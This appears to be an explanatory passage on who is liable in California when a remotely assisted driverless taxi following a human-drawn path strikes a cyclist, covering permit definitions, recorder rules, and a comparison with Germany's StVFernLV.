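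In California, ordinary negligence and product liability law determine who must compensate the cyclist, not the DMV's rules. Before testing, a company must prove that it can pay judgments of up to $5 million, and one with a commercial fleet must also provide proof of financial responsibility. These requirements make it more likely that money is available, but they do not establish fault.

The cyclist could argue that the company's software was defective, that the remote person was careless, or both. An employer is usually responsible for an employee's careless work, but its responsibility for an independent contractor's is less automatic. The DMV allows companies to use either employees or contractors for this role. If the person worked abroad, a claim against the company would also be more practical than one against the individual.

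California's definition of the driving task also leaves it unclear who counts as a remote driver. The definition includes "maneuver planning" but excludes the selection of "destinations and waypoints". A waypoint can mean a stop several streets away or a point two metres ahead in a drawn path. If the points in a drawn path count as waypoints, a person who draws a path around a van is only an assistant. Otherwise, that person is planning a manoeuvre and may be a remote driver who needs a permit.

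The case for treating the person as an assistant is stronger if the taxi checks the path and performs the driving task, because the rules expressly allow assistants to give a vehicle revised goals or tasks. The case is weaker if the taxi follows the line without watching for cyclists. The same question arises for Waymo's tool that prompts a car to creep at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles.

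Evidence could matter as much as definitions in deciding who is responsible. For remotely driven vehicles, Germany's StVFernLV requires the keeper to store commands sent to the vehicle and to give injured people the data they need to pursue a claim. California requires a recorder with at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, but the rule does not mention the remote person's instructions. If that person drew the path 40 seconds before the collision, the cyclist might need the company's separate records to find out what the person saw and sent.

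All seven companies told Senator Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. If the taxi accepted a path into a cyclist's way, that assurance could make it harder for the company to put all the blame on the person who drew the path.
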